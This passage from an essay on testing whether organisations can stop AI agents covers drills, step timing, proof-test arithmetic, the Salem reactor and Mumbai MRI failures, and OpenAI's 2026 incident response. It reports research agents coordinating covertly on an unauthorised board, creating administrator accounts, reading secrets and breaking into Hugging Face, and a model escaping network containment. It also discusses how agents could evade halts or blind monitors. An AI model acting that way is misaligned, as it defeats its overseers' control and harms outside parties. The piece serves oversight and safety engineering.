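|---|---|
| 1 month | 58% |
| 3 months | 26% |
| 6 months | 21% |
| 12 months | 15% |

The monthly group did much better than the others, but monthly practice was harder to keep up. Only 26 people in that group completed the trial, compared with 46 to 48 in each of the others, and those who stayed may have been the keenest. The figures also don't separate forgetting from the effect of having practised more often.

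Pressing a stop button takes no skill, unlike chest compressions, which depend on depth and rhythm. But people are likely to forget where the button is and when to press it. Casner, Geven and Recker (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, found a similar difference among 16 airline pilots in a 747 simulator. The pilots could still scan the instruments and handle the aircraft well, even if they rarely flew by hand. They had more trouble with the mental tasks that automation normally handles, such as keeping track of their position without a map display or recognising that an instrument had failed.

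An annual drill can also reach fewer people than it seems to. If ten engineers take turns on call and each drill tests whoever is on duty, each engineer can expect to take part about once in ten years. In that time, suppliers redesign their consoles and new engineers join the rota.

Short, frequent practice would suit this kind of knowledge better. At each on-call handover, the incoming engineer could take about a minute to open the stop page, check that the login works and say aloud which agents the button would halt. Longer drills a few times a year could then cover noticing a problem and deciding whether to stop the agents.

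### Breaking software on purpose

Large internet companies hold live drills on the systems that serve their customers. Since 2006, Google has run disaster recovery tests in which teams disable parts of its systems or pretend that an office has become unreachable. Netflix wrote a program called Chaos Monkey that switches off its servers at random during working hours, when engineers are at their desks to deal with whatever breaks. Causing failures on purpose is called fault injection, and it finds weaknesses that nobody would think to bring up at a tabletop exercise.

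Google's engineers have described a test that went further than they intended. They blocked access to one test database, out of about a hundred databases, to find services with hidden dependencies on it. Within minutes, people inside and outside the company could no longer use important services. The engineers called off the test and tried to reverse the change, but this failed. They restored access another way within an hour.

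The test revealed the hidden dependencies. It also revealed that the rollback procedure didn't work, which was arguably more important because the engineers had relied on it to keep the test safe. They had never tried the rollback in a test environment. Google now requires such a trial before large tests of this kind. A company planning to halt a live agent should likewise check beforehand that it can restart the agent and recover its unfinished work.

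Like the 747 pilots, Facebook's engineers did well at what they had rehearsed when the company's services went down in October 2021. The company had long practised "storms", in which it took a whole data centre or region offline, and its engineers credited these with helping them bring services back without overloading the system. But they had never rehearsed losing the network between all the data centres, and that failure locked them out of their own tools.

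These companies can run live tests partly because their systems are built to lose a server without customers noticing. An AI agent may have no spare to take over. A more cautious drill would use a decoy, a harmless agent that runs in the same harness and appears on the same console as the real ones but works on invented records. The organiser can make it misbehave, and staff can halt it with the real button. This drill would not show what damage halting a real agent might do, so the company should also halt each real agent occasionally, at a quiet time and with its owner watching.

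### The stand-down drill

In November 2026, Homeland Security Newswire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* proposed a "stand-down drill", in which an organisation tells its AI agents to stop, then checks that they have stopped all activity and can no longer reach any systems. The article argues that agents should have no access to systems until they have passed the drill, particularly in national security and critical infrastructure, and that the drill must cover agents working as a team.

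The case for testing teams of agents comes from the Hugging Face break-in. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, found that roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents, which were supposed to work separately, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them then took part in the attack. OpenAI says these were research systems with reduced safeguards, but testing one agent at a time could not have exposed what they did together.

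The number of agents matters even if they never communicate. Suppose a stop command works on 99% of agents and each failure is independent of the others. A test on a single agent would almost certainly succeed, but with 1,200 agents, about 12 would keep running, and the chance of stopping every one would be about six in a million. If all the agents instead depend on one shared control, such as a single credential, it will stop all of them or none, so a small test is more informative.

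Agents in a team can also leave work for one another. One agent may have asked another to carry on in an hour, or left instructions in a shared folder that a new agent will read tomorrow. Before the drill, an organiser should plant a few such requests and instructions, along with a scheduled job and a sub-agent, and see whether staff find them all. The check also has to last longer than the longest delay, because five minutes of watching won't catch a job set for two in the morning.

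Homeland Security Newswire describes agents that "obey an order to stop" but does not specify how the order works. If it is a typed request, a model that complies in a drill may not comply in an emergency. The proposal's standard for success is sensible, though, because it requires that the agents have lost their access, not just that they appear inactive.

A stand-down drill mostly tests the control and the agents. The organiser picks the time and gives the order, so nobody has to notice a problem or decide what to do about it. To test people as well, an organisation would have to start the drill with a symptom instead of an order.

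### Working without the agent

Once an agent has stopped, somebody may have to do its work. Staff who can't do that work will be reluctant to stop the agent, because a false stop is more disruptive when the work has to wait until the agent is running again. Some AI safety writers therefore want organisations to prove that they could manage without AI for a set period, such as 72 hours, under realistic pressure.

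People who supervise a reliable system for years may lose the ability to do the job themselves, even though they are still in charge according to the manual. In a chemical plant that uses AI to choose its settings, operators would still have their instruments, alarms and emergency shutdown, but newer operators may never have run the process without the AI's suggestions. A plant could set a target, such as reaching stable manual control within 30 minutes, and test in a simulator whether operators can meet it.

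The right length and difficulty of a drill depend on the agent's work. An agent that drafts marketing emails can stay off for three days without any drill. Other agents may do more work than their human colleagues could take over. Suppose an agent handles 2,000 customer conversations a day, and the company has 20 people who can each handle 40. Together they can cover 800, so a drill that requires normal service will fail however skilled they are. Practising how to choose which 800 customers to help first would be more useful.

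### OpenAI's drill policy

OpenAI once planned to hold drills at least once a year. Under its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), a policy on catastrophic risks, an internal Safety Advisory Group would call them. The drills were meant to build "muscle memory" for foreseeable emergencies and to test whether the company's response would withstand pressure from its business and culture. The second aim is unusual, and it is valuable because commercial pressure is a likely reason for people at an AI company to hesitate.

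The plan lasted 16 months, until April 2025, when OpenAI said in the list of changes in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) that it would "deprioritize safety drills" and concentrate on continuously red-teaming its safeguards, meaning attacking them to find weaknesses.

The change has some merit. A yearly drill yields one result a year, while red-teaming can produce thousands, and a safeguard that prevents an incident is better than a well-rehearsed response to one. But red-teaming mostly tests the safeguards, not whether an engineer woken at three in the morning will halt an expensive training run. The 2025 framework comes closest to covering this in an appendix of possible tests, which includes studying whether people understand a monitor's warnings and act on them before significant harm occurs. Such a study would effectively be a drill, but OpenAI lists it only as an example.

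The Hugging Face break-in made the response to alerts more urgent. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published in August, describes a new rule for the company's most serious alerts. Each one pages the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The announcement doesn't mention drills, but they could yet return, since Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI was also rewriting the Preparedness Framework at the time.

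A month later the company had an unplanned test. On 20 September a research model that should have had no internet access found a gap in the filtering and contacted an outside chatbot. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until somebody stopped it by hand. If the 30-minute rule applied to this alert, staff missed the limit by about two hours.

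The organiser of a drill could have rehearsed this by disabling the automatic stop without telling anyone, then timing how long the person on duty took to notice that the run was still going. People who trust an automatic shutdown have little reason to check that it worked, and they can mistake an acknowledged alert for a solved problem.

OpenAI has since strengthened both the control and the red-teaming. In November it announced a central stop for its research systems, described in OpenAI's *Control Room*. Before a computer running a model handles a request, it checks with Control Room that the job may continue, and refuses the request if someone has stopped the job. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that teams of OpenAI's strongest models now continuously try to break out of their isolated environments. This is a demanding test of containment, but again it doesn't test the people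 on duty.

It is unclear whether any laboratory, regulator or government has published the results of a live shutdown drill. Neither version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework contains any, nor does its August announcement. OpenAI may hold drills privately, and its separate governance framework covers incident response (OpenAI, 2026). Anthropic promised in its October 2024 safety policy to run exercises for incidents such as having to restrict access to a model. Unless laboratories publish their drill times, outsiders can't tell which ones have practised and which have only a policy. A laboratory could publish how long each step took without revealing anything useful to an attacker.

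### Timing each step

OpenAI says Control Room halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s new kill switch can stop ‘rogue’ AI models in 35 seconds*, the delay arises because the system stores recent permissions to cope with heavy traffic, and 35 seconds is the longest it can last after Control Room receives the instruction. The figure therefore covers only the operating step.

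In its August targets, OpenAI aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring picking up concerning activity, and gave staff another 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm before using the control. Adding Control Room's 35 seconds brings the total to just over an hour, of which the control accounts for about 1%. These are upper limits, so most cases should be faster, but a company that advertised only the 35 seconds would be reporting the step that least needs improvement.

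A drill should record when each step ends:

| Step | The step ends when |
|---|---|
| Noticing | A person acknowledges the alert or reports the problem |
| Deciding | Somebody says or writes that the system must stop |
| Finding | The right control is on the screen and the person is logged in |
| Operating | The person presses it |
| Confirming | The person has checked a separate record and seen no further activity |

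Timing starts at the first harmful action, which the organiser can identify because they arranged it. Starting at the alert would leave out any delay in the monitoring. Screen recordings and system logs can supply most of the times, so nobody has to time the engineer by hand.

The published times for 20 September show why it matters to break down the total time. In the two and a half hours before the manual stop, staff may have believed that the automatic shutdown had worked, argued about whether to intervene, or looked for the right control. A better display would address the first problem, a clearer rule the second, and a link in the alert the third. The total time alone gives no reason to choose one remedy over another.

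Average halt times can mislead too. Suppose a company runs 20 drills with the agent that deletes 200 records a minute. In 18 of them, staff halt it in three minutes. In the other two, the engineer's login has expired, and the halt takes 23 minutes. The average is five minutes, or 1,000 lost records, although no drill took five minutes. A three-minute halt loses 600 records and a 23-minute halt loses 4,600. If the company has only 1,500 records, the agent deletes them all in both slow drills. The company should report the slowest times and the share of drills that missed the deadline, alongside the average.

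The people in the drill should not know that it is coming. Warned staff keep their laptops open, check their passwords and suspect every alert, so they respond faster than they would on an ordinary night. But someone who believes the emergency is real may shut down far more than the organiser intended, so one or two people need to know about the drill, watch it throughout and be able to call it off. Staff should also know that unannounced drills happen and that nobody will be punished for a slow one. Otherwise they will learn to hide the mistakes that the drill is meant to reveal.

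### What a clean record proves

Suppose a company holds 20 unannounced drills, and staff halt the agent before the deadline every time. The true failure rate could still be fairly high. If the chance of failure in each drill is p, the chance of 20 successes in a row is (1 − p)²⁰. To find the highest failure rate that remains plausible, set this equal to 5%:

(1 − p)²⁰ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.14

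After 20 successful drills in a row, the upper limit on the true failure rate is 14% at 95% confidence, because a higher rate would produce such a run less than 5% of the time. The real rate may be far lower, but 20 drills can't show that. Dividing three by the number of drills gives a quick approximation of the limit, in this case 15%.

| Drills without a failure | Upper limit on the failure rate (95% confidence) |
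|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

At one drill a year, the minimum in OpenAI's 2023 framework, a company would need 20 years without a failure to bring the upper limit on the failure rate down to 14%. A single failure in those 20 drills would raise it to about 22%. No number of drills brings the limit to zero, so an organisation can't be completely sure that its agents will stop, which is what Homeland Security Newswire calls for. The organisation has to choose a failure rate it can accept, which should be lower for an agent that controls a power station than for one that answers customers.

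The calculation also assumes that the drills resemble the emergency and that one result doesn't affect the next. Twenty drills with the same engineer and the same agent are mostly evidence about that engineer and that agent. The 747 pilots' 18 correct responses to familiar emergencies give an upper limit of about 15% for the failure rate in such emergencies, but couldn't have been used to predict the errors the pilots made in unfamiliar ones.

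Few companies will hold 299 drills with their staff, but software can test the button without them by pressing it on a decoy agent every night. After 299 nights without a failure, the upper limit on the button's failure rate is down to 1%. If the limit for the staff is still 14%, the next drill should test the staff.

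## When the control is used and the system keeps running

A system can keep running even after someone notices the problem, decides quickly and presses the right button. Sometimes the control doesn't work, as with OpenAI's automatic shutdown on 20 September 2026, and sometimes it stops only part of the system. In either case, the person who pressed the button may believe the emergency is over.

### The Salem breakers

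On 22 February 1983, operators were starting up Unit 1 of the Salem nuclear plant in New Jersey when the water in its steam generators fell too low. The protection system sent a shutdown signal, but the reactor kept running.

Electric power holds a reactor's control rods out of the core. Salem's protection system was designed to shut the reactor down by opening two circuit breakers, either of which could cut that power and let the rods drop. Both breakers stayed closed. The operators had already seen the water level falling and were shutting the reactor down by hand, and they succeeded about three seconds later. The operator at the switch had accidentally pulled its handle off and had to put it back first, according to the NRC's *Salem Restart Status Report* (1983).

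The operators' manual shutdown came so close to the automatic one that nobody noticed the automatic one had failed. The NRC's analysis of the events, *LER No. 272/83-011 and -012*, explains that the investigation focused on why the operators had acted by hand. The plant then started up again.

On 25 February both breakers failed again, and the operators shut the reactor down by hand 25 seconds after the signal. They took about 30 minutes to realise the automatic system had failed. The control room had a red light for reactor trips (emergency shutdowns), but the operators the NRC interviewed could not say whether it meant that the system had signalled a trip or that the breakers had opened. Staff discovered the first failure only on 26 February, when they re-examined a computer printout in response to the NRC's questions.

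The nuclear industry calls this kind of failure an "anticipated transient without scram", and *Anticipated transient without scram events at Salem* describes it as a first for an American commercial reactor. Salem was running at 20% power or less both times, and the failures did no damage, but the NRC analysis put the combined chance of core damage at 0.46%, or about 1 in 220. The NRC fined Salem's owners $850,000, its largest fine up to then, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fission Stories #106*.

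The manual switch worked because it used both of the mechanisms that could open each breaker. The automatic signal used only the one that acted when it lost power, and that mechanism's latch had jammed in both breakers. The other mechanism acted when it received power. NRC's *Issue 75* records that plants with this kind of design had to connect the automatic signal to the second mechanism too, and that all plants had to test their different trip mechanisms independently.

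The second breaker helped less than it seemed to, because the same neglect affected both. Suppose each breaker fails once in 100 attempts. If the failures are independent, both fail once in 10,000 attempts. If one failure in ten has a cause that affects both breakers, such as missing lubricant, both fail about once in 1,000 attempts.

A company can make the same mistake with an AI agent. Two stop buttons on different pages are little better than one if both send their command through the same harness. A credential that staff can revoke at an outside company is a better backup.

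The operators also needed to use their backup sooner. The NRC told the plant to have them trip the reactor by hand whenever the panels clearly showed that the system had signaled a trip, without first assessing the state of the whole plant. In the worst case the NRC considered, the operators would have about a minute and a half to act. The plant retrained its operators within weeks, but when the NRC looked at five of their written tests, only one listed all seven steps of the manual procedure correctly. The NRC asked the plant to let operators walk through the steps in the control room until they could do them.

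### Why testing had not revealed the fault

Salem's staff had tested one of the two breakers each month by opening it with the mechanism that later jammed, so each was tested every two months. Both breakers had also worked in real shutdowns on 20 February, two days before they failed.

A latch that sticks only occasionally can pass a test and fail hours later. One draft of Salem's new test programme would have accepted a device that failed once, as long as enough successes followed. The NRC and its consultants rejected this because a single failure showed that something was seriously wrong with the mechanism. Engineers who test software should be equally strict. If an agent's stop button fails and then works on the second try, they shouldn't record a pass, because the button may fail again in an emergency.

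The plant had also done no preventive maintenance on the breakers since installing them. After a similar breaker failed at Salem's other reactor in January 1983, staff cleaned and lubricated the mechanisms at Unit 1 but did not follow the manufacturer's latest recommendations. They recorded the job as unrelated to safety, so it needed no quality review.

Testing may have contributed to the failure. The NRC considered wear from frequent use, made worse by poor lubrication, the most probable cause, and the plant had also been opening the breakers every week with the other mechanism. The agency had the plant cut those tests to once a month. Testing a software stop can also cause problems, by interrupting useful work or leaving the stop switched off by mistake, although it doesn't wear the button out.

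### The MRI scanner in Mumbai

An MRI scanner's main magnet normally stays on even when nobody is being scanned. On 8 November 2014, according to AuntMinnie, a hospital worker in Mumbai carried an oxygen cylinder into a scanner room, and the magnet pulled in the cylinder and trapped him and a technician against the machine.

The scanner had an emergency switch to shut off the magnetic field. PG Times' *Hospital says GE took 4 hrs for a 30-sec job* (2014), a reposted newspaper report, gives the hospital's account. Officials said staff should have been able to free the men within 30 seconds, but the switch malfunctioned and they were stuck for four hours. About 20 people tried to pull the cylinder away. An engineer from the manufacturer, GE Healthcare, arrived after an hour but could not turn off the magnet either. Three more engineers arrived about two and a half hours after the accident,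 replaced a circuit and shut the magnet down. The worker had a fractured elbow, and the technician had a punctured bladder and severe internal bleeding.

The hospital blamed GE, which it said had serviced the scanner six months earlier. GE told Health Imaging that a recall it began two months later followed a single incident in India, in which someone had disconnected the shut-off unit. It called this human error on site, not a product defect. The MRI safety specialist Emanuel Kanal, quoted in Radiology Business, traced the recall to the Mumbai accident. If he is right, the hospital's and GE's accounts are partly compatible, since a disconnected unit would seem like a broken switch to anyone pressing it. It is unclear from these accounts who disconnected the unit, or when.

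The recall covered 12,968 scanners, 5,708 of them in the United States, according to the American Hospital Association (2015). In its letter to hospitals, GE Healthcare's *Urgent Medical Device Correction*, the company warned that pressing the button on a disconnected unit would not shut down the magnet. It asked them to run a four-step test:

1. Check that the charger's power light is on.
2. Hold down the battery test switch for 15 seconds and check that the battery light stays on.
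3. Move the heater test switch to position A and check its light.
4. Move the same switch to position B and check the light again.

Kanal described the test as a five-minute procedure. GE recommended doing it weekly. *FDA Issues Class 1 Recall for GE Healthcare MRI Systems* (Fornell, 2015) notes that the operator manuals already advised regular tests. A weekly test could have revealed the problem in Mumbai if the unit had been disconnected for more than a week. The hospital could then have closed the scanner until somebody repaired it.

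The test deliberately leaves the magnet on, because an emergency shutdown boils off the liquid helium that cools the superconducting magnet and may put the scanner out of use for days. Hospitals therefore have good reason not to press the red button for practice, and need a way to check most of the mechanism without pressing it.

### How often to test a stop

A proof test is a periodic check that the stop mechanism itself works, whoever operates it. Without one, a stop that breaks may stay broken for months, until someone needs it. People notice a broken light switch because they use it every day, but they may go years without using an emergency stop.

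HSE's *Partial Proof Testing Example*, from Britain's workplace safety regulator, gives a simple way to estimate how often a stop will be dead when somebody needs it:

average probability of failure on demand ≈ hidden failure rate × test interval ÷ 2

The failure rate multiplied by the interval between tests is roughly the chance that the stop breaks during that interval. The formula divides this by two because the stop is equally likely to break at any point in the interval, so a stop that breaks stays broken for half the interval on average.

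Suppose a stop button develops a hidden fault once every ten years on average, a rate of 0.1 a year.

| Test interval | Calculation | Chance that the stop is dead when needed |
|---|---|---|
| One year | 0.1 × 1 ÷ 2 | 5%, or 1 in 20 |
| One month | 0.1 × 1/12 ÷ 2 | 0.42%, or 1 in 240 |

Monthly tests make an emergency stop button 12 times less likely to be broken when it is needed. The button still breaks just as often, but staff find out sooner and can repair it.

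The 5% is an average over the year. The chance that the stop fails is close to zero just after the annual test and nearly 10% just before the next one. A company about to do something risky, such as giving an agent access to its payment system, should therefore test the stop that morning instead of relying on the last annual test.

The formula is accurate only when its result is small. If nobody tests this button for ten years, the formula gives an average chance of 50% that the button is dead, but the exact average is about 37%. By the end of the ten years, the chance has reached 63%. The formula also assumes that staff repair faults quickly, that each test finds every fault, and that people need the stop no more than about once a year. The assumption about tests did not hold for Salem's breakers, which passed a test and then failed two days later.

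The failure rate is the hardest number to estimate for software. A button on a web page doesn't corrode, but an update can disconnect it from the agent. If a supplier releases 50 updates a year and one in 500 breaks the stop, the rate is again 0.1 a year. Those failures happen at known times, so the best time to test is straight after each update. A monthly test might leave a broken stop in place for four weeks. After Salem, the NRC similarly required plants to test safety equipment following maintenance, before putting it back into service.

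### What a partial test misses

A test may not reveal every fault. HSE's *Proof Testing of Safety Instrumented Systems in the Onshore Chemical / Specialist Industry* lists several obstacles to testing. Some components, such as the canisters of powder that suppress explosions, would be destroyed by a test. For others, the usual test can't be done while the plant is running, or would put workers in danger.

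HSE's example is a valve that has to close in an emergency. A full test requires a plant shutdown and is done every four years. With an assumed 0.016 dangerous failures a year, the valve has a 3.2% chance of failing when needed. Staff can also move it part of the way every three months without a shutdown, which reveals just over half of the faults and reduces the chance to about 1.5%. Doing the partial test every hour would only reduce it to about 1.4%, because the remaining faults would still go undetected for up to four years.

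An AI company would face the same limit if it tested its stop button every night on a decoy agent. Suppose the button develops hidden faults at a rate of 0.1 a year, as before, and the decoy tests reveal 80% of them. Staff could find the other 20% only by halting a real agent.

| Tests on the decoy | Tests on a real agent | Chance that the stop is dead when needed |
|---|---|---|
| None | Yearly | 5% |
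| Nightly | Yearly | 1% |
| Hourly | Yearly | 1% |
| Nightly | Monthly | 0.09% |

The nightly decoy test is well worth having, but running it every hour instead would add almost nothing. Once the company has that test, it gains more by halting a real agent more often.

Even a full test misses some faults. In lecture notes on safety systems, Lundteigen (2007) describes hidden failures that appear in a real emergency but not in a functional test, because the conditions differ. For example, a stop command may work on one agent in a test but time out when it has to reach 1,200 at once. A more realistic test might reveal that fault, but repeating the same test more often won't.

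### OpenAI's response in July 2026

The agents that broke into Hugging Face were taking cybersecurity tests on OpenAI's research systems. OpenAI writes in its technical report on the incident that its staff first repaired a server and resumed the tests, then spent ten days shutting down what they had missed.

On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity on the research network. Responders traced it to one of these tests, and the on-call staff advised them that they did not need to stop it. Late on 4 July the agents' heavy use of an internal server made it unavailable. Staff investigated the next day and found that somebody had gained administrator-level control of the server. They took it offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials.

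A rebuilt server came online on 6 July, with blocks on the weaknesses that staff had found, and the tests resumed on 7 July. By 8 July, less than two days after the rebuild, agents were misusing the server again. They broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July.

The staff had fixed a real problem and reported it to the server software's developer. But the server also carried the agents' message board, and the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the board or understand its importance, so they could reasonably think that repairing the server had solved the problem. Salem's managers had likewise restarted their reactor without knowing what had gone wrong. Afterwards the NRC required every plant to analyse an unplanned shutdown before restarting, and to keep the data needed for the analysis.

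OpenAI's second response began with another alert on 19 July. The times are in UTC.

| Date | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| 19 July, 12:03 | Its monitoring tool raised an alert about unusual account activity |
| 19 July, 17:37 | Responders began stopping the active evaluations |
| 20 July, first hours | They ended six pods (bundles of running software) and removed 22 administrator accounts, all created by the agents, and disabled 311 file repositories used for messages |
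| 20 July | They blocked the evaluation from starting again and found evidence linking the agents to Hugging Face |
| By 23 July | Staff reported that all work using the family of research models had shut down, and locked away the models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model |
| 25 July | OpenAI stopped all training and use of the main model involved, and of models derived from it |
| 29 July | Staff shut down one more saved version from the same family, which they had found after the 23 July report |

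More than five and a half hours passed between the alert and the first stops. In that time, agents read 956 stored secrets, such as access keys, and at 16:48 one created an administrator account. Responders deleted the account at 00:55 the next morning, more than seven hours after they began stopping the evaluations. An account like this can remain after the agent that created it is gone, and another agent can use it later.

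OpenAI began stopping the active evaluations within hours, but the last known version of the model ran until the tenth day after the alert. OpenAI describes that version as "low-traffic", which may explain why staff missed it, since people looking for the source of a problem tend to find the busiest programs first.

The 23 July report also seems to have been premature in another way, since OpenAI records a further halt to training and use on 25 July. The later halt may have covered kinds of work that the earlier one did not. Either way, readers at the time probably took "reported shut down" to mean more than it did.

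### The changes OpenAI plans

OpenAI's planned reforms address four of the five steps of a stop fairly directly. The table lists the main reforms and what remains to be shown for each.

| Change | Steps it addresses | What is not yet shown |
|---|---|---|
| A tool to find and halt evaluations across the company | Finding, operating | That it reaches every copy, including quiet ones |
| A pause if staff can't rule out a false alarm within 30 minutes | Deciding | That staff follow the rule under pressure |
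| Automatic termination if nobody answers an alert | Deciding, operating | That the termination works when needed |
| Clearer decision rights and triggers for escalation | Deciding | That they settle disputes quickly enough |

**Finding and halting evaluations.** In July, responders had to track down evaluations, accounts and copies of the model across the research systems. The planned tool would let them select work by type, kind of agent or task, then halt all of it. Control Room, the central stop that OpenAI announced in November, appears to provide at least part of this. A tool like this can't halt a model that is missing from its list, so the test would be whether Control Room could have found the low-traffic version on 19 July instead of ten days later.

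OpenAI's 30-minute pause rule covers its most serious alerts, and the expanded monitoring behind it also helps OpenAI notice problems earlier. OpenAI requires this monitoring for all reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and evaluations that involve tools, for models at least as capable as its GPT-5.6 Sol. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls Model Security With Sandboxing, 30-Minute Alerts, and Training Pauses* reports that the monitoring takes roughly 20% of the computing used to run the monitored models. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* that OpenAI also paused some of its training for two weeks after the incident.

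If the rule had applied on 19 July, staff would have had to pause the evaluations by 12:33, before the agents read the 956 secrets. They actually started pausing them at 17:37. The rule might have made an even bigger difference on 27 June, when the responders knew that the activity was real but judged that it didn't require a stop. Under the new rule, they could not have continued for that reason. This assumes that the June alert would have counted as one of the most serious, which is far from certain.

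OpenAI says that its current monitoring would have caught the early activity and paged the security team more than a day before the break-in. This is plausible, but the company built that monitoring after learning what the agents had done, so a better test is whether it catches the next incident, which may look quite different. A page also achieves little if the people who receive it let the run continue, as they did in June.

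OpenAI is working on a system that would automatically end an evaluation if the people it pages don't respond within a short time. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* quotes a more ambitious goal, "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues". Stopping by default avoids a delay when everyone is asleep, but it relies entirely on a mechanism that may not work.

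In the September incident, somebody acknowledged the alert but the run continued, so a timer that needed only an acknowledgement would have switched off. The timer should keep counting until a person has either cleared the alert or confirmed that the run has ended.

OpenAI plans to specify who may pause work, isolate systems, notify other companies and approve a restart. Given what happened after 7 July, naming someone to approve the restart could matter as much as naming someone to order the stop. That person should ask whether engineers have fixed the known fault and what else the agents had been doing. The plan also includes triggers based on severity, such as agents coordinating without permission. Under that trigger, the message board alone would have been a reason to escalate.

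None of these changes directly requires anyone to confirm that a halt is complete. OpenAI does plan regular automated probes, which amount to proof tests, to check whether its controls work as intended. These could reveal a broken control before an emergency, but responders would still need a way to find anything the control had failed to stop.

### Confirming that everything has stopped

To confirm a halt, people need a list of what was running and evidence that it has stopped. They should prepare the list beforehand and get the evidence from something other than the system they tried to halt.

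The inventory should include every copy of the model, every agent and scheduled job, and the accounts and credentials they use. An inventory updated by hand every quarter will soon be wrong. It is safer for the software that launches agents to record each one automatically and block any that it can't record. The agents must not be able to edit the inventory, and staff need to be able to read it when the agents' systems are down.

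After a stop, staff check that every agent in the inventory has stopped and that everything they find is listed there. Suppose a company's inventory lists 40 agents, and staff can confirm that 39 have stopped. They have to treat the last one as running until they find it. If they also find three administrator accounts that aren't in the inventory, those may be a colleague's forgotten experiment, or the agents may have created them, as happened 22 times at OpenAI. Without the inventory, staff could miss both the missing agent and the extra accounts.

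The comparison matters most for anything that is rarely active, because watching for activity is a poor way to find it. If an agent acts at random times, at an average rate of r, the chance of seeing nothing during a period t is

e^(−r × t)

If an agent that deletes 200 records a minute is still running, it has only about a 4% chance of deleting nothing for one second. But a running model that receives one request a day has a 96% chance of doing nothing in any given hour, so staff would have to watch for three days to reduce the chance of missing it to 5%. For quiet copies like the one OpenAI found on 29 July, it is quicker to look them up in an inventory and shut them down individually.

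Salem's operators could not tell whether a red light meant that the breakers had opened, but they could check whether the control rods had dropped and the reactor's power was falling. Those signs come from the reactor itself, so they would reveal a failed shutdown even if the breaker panel was wrong.

The console for an AI agent should show "Stop requested" when someone presses the button, and "Stopped" only when a separate source confirms that the activity has ended. If it shows "Stopped" as soon as it sends the command, the operator can't tell whether the control worked.

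The source also has to be out of the agents' reach. On 19 July, OpenAI's agents read secrets that included credentials belonging to the company's security monitoring tool. OpenAI does not report that they used these to blind the tool, but an agent with such access might be able to. Records held by an outside company, such as a bank's list of transfers, are harder for an agent to alter.

An empty log may mean that the agents have stopped or that the monitoring has failed. Before relying on it, staff can create a harmless event, such as a test login, and check that the log records it. If it doesn't, they can't use the log to tell whether the agents have stopped.

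For a company with a handful of agents, the whole check could fit on one page:

| What to check | Where to look | Count it as stopped when |
|---|---|---|
| Copies of the model | The model service's usage records | The service refuses a test request to each copy |
| Agents and sub-agents | The hosting company's list of running programs | None of them is on the list |
| Scheduled jobs | The program that runs the schedule | Someone has cancelled each job |
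| Credentials | Each outside service | A test login fails and no session remains open |
| Instructions already sent | The company that received them | That company has cancelled or completed each one |

To check several of the rows, staff deliberately try something that should fail, such as logging in with a revoked credential. This takes seconds and gives stronger evidence than waiting for an agent to try. If staff can't check a row, perhaps because an outside company is closed for the night, they should record that part of the system as still running and tell whoever takes over the next shift.

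## What the rules require and how ready organisations are

Many organisations have never found out how long they would take to stop an AI system, or to confirm that everything had stopped. In February 2026 ISACA, an association for people who audit, secure and govern computer systems, asked 681 such professionals in Europe how quickly their organisation could halt an AI system after a security incident. ISACA's *Most organisations cannot say how quickly they could halt an AI system* (2026) reports that 59% did not know and 21% said it could do so within half an hour.

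### What the ISACA poll measures

In the full worldwide poll, 56% of respondents did not know how long it would take to halt an AI system, according to ISACA's *Global survey of 3,400+ digital trust professionals reveals gaps in policy* (2026). Infosecurity Magazine's *Most Cybersecurity Staff Don’t Know How Fast They Could Stop a Cyber-Attack* reports that another 32% thought they could do it within an hour and 7% expected to need longer. ISACA also found that 39% did not know whether their organisation had a documented process for shutting down or overriding AI systems. The European figures are an early release from the same poll, so they don't independently confirm the global ones.

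The European answers don't quite support ISACA's conclusion that most organisations might leave a faulty system running for over half an hour. A privacy officer who answered "don't know" may work with an engineer who could halt the system in a minute. Other respondents may have overestimated how quickly their organisation could stop a system. About four in five of those who gave a time chose an hour or less, but the poll didn't ask them to demonstrate it, and some may have been thinking of a control they had never used.

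The poll therefore measures what people know, not how fast they can act. That knowledge still matters, because someone who doesn't know whether a shutdown procedure exists is unlikely to use it in an emergency. Among the European respondents, 20% also did not know who would ultimately be accountable if an AI system caused harm. A comment published by ISACA lists what an acceptable-use policy leaves out, including decision authority, fallback options and tested procedures. A company would learn more from a timed walk-through with whichever engineer is on call than from the poll.

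### What stopped harmful AI systems

Perez studied real cases in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near harms. The May 2026 version held 1,480 incidents. Perez used 80 to develop the classification rules and had two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, independently classify the other 1,400. After he removed incidents in which AI was incidental to the harm, 1,213 remained.

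In 972 of these, or 80%, nothing stopped the system. This uses a strict definition of a stop, which excludes withdrawing a system after the harm is complete. In 2016, for example, a security robot in a Silicon Valley shopping mall ran into a small child and then resumed its patrol. The mall docked its robots within days, but Perez counts the case as having no stop.

Institutions carried out most of the 241 stops. Companies withdrew their own products in 76 cases, government agencies intervened in 58, courts in 41, and platforms or cloud providers in 34. Automatic cut-offs inside the system accounted for only 32.

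For cases in which nothing stopped the system, Perez asked whether anything could have. In 340 of them, somebody had a usable stop, either a switch or a legal power, and did not use it. In the other 632, nobody had a usable stop, although one was possible. Perez calls this gap legal if the technical means existed but nobody had the authority to use or require them, and technical if the means had yet to be built. Of the 632 gaps, 506 were legal, but the share varied greatly.

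| Kind of case | Share of gaps that were legal |
|---|---|
| Economic harm | 92% |
| Societal harm | 90% |
| Informational harm | 83% |
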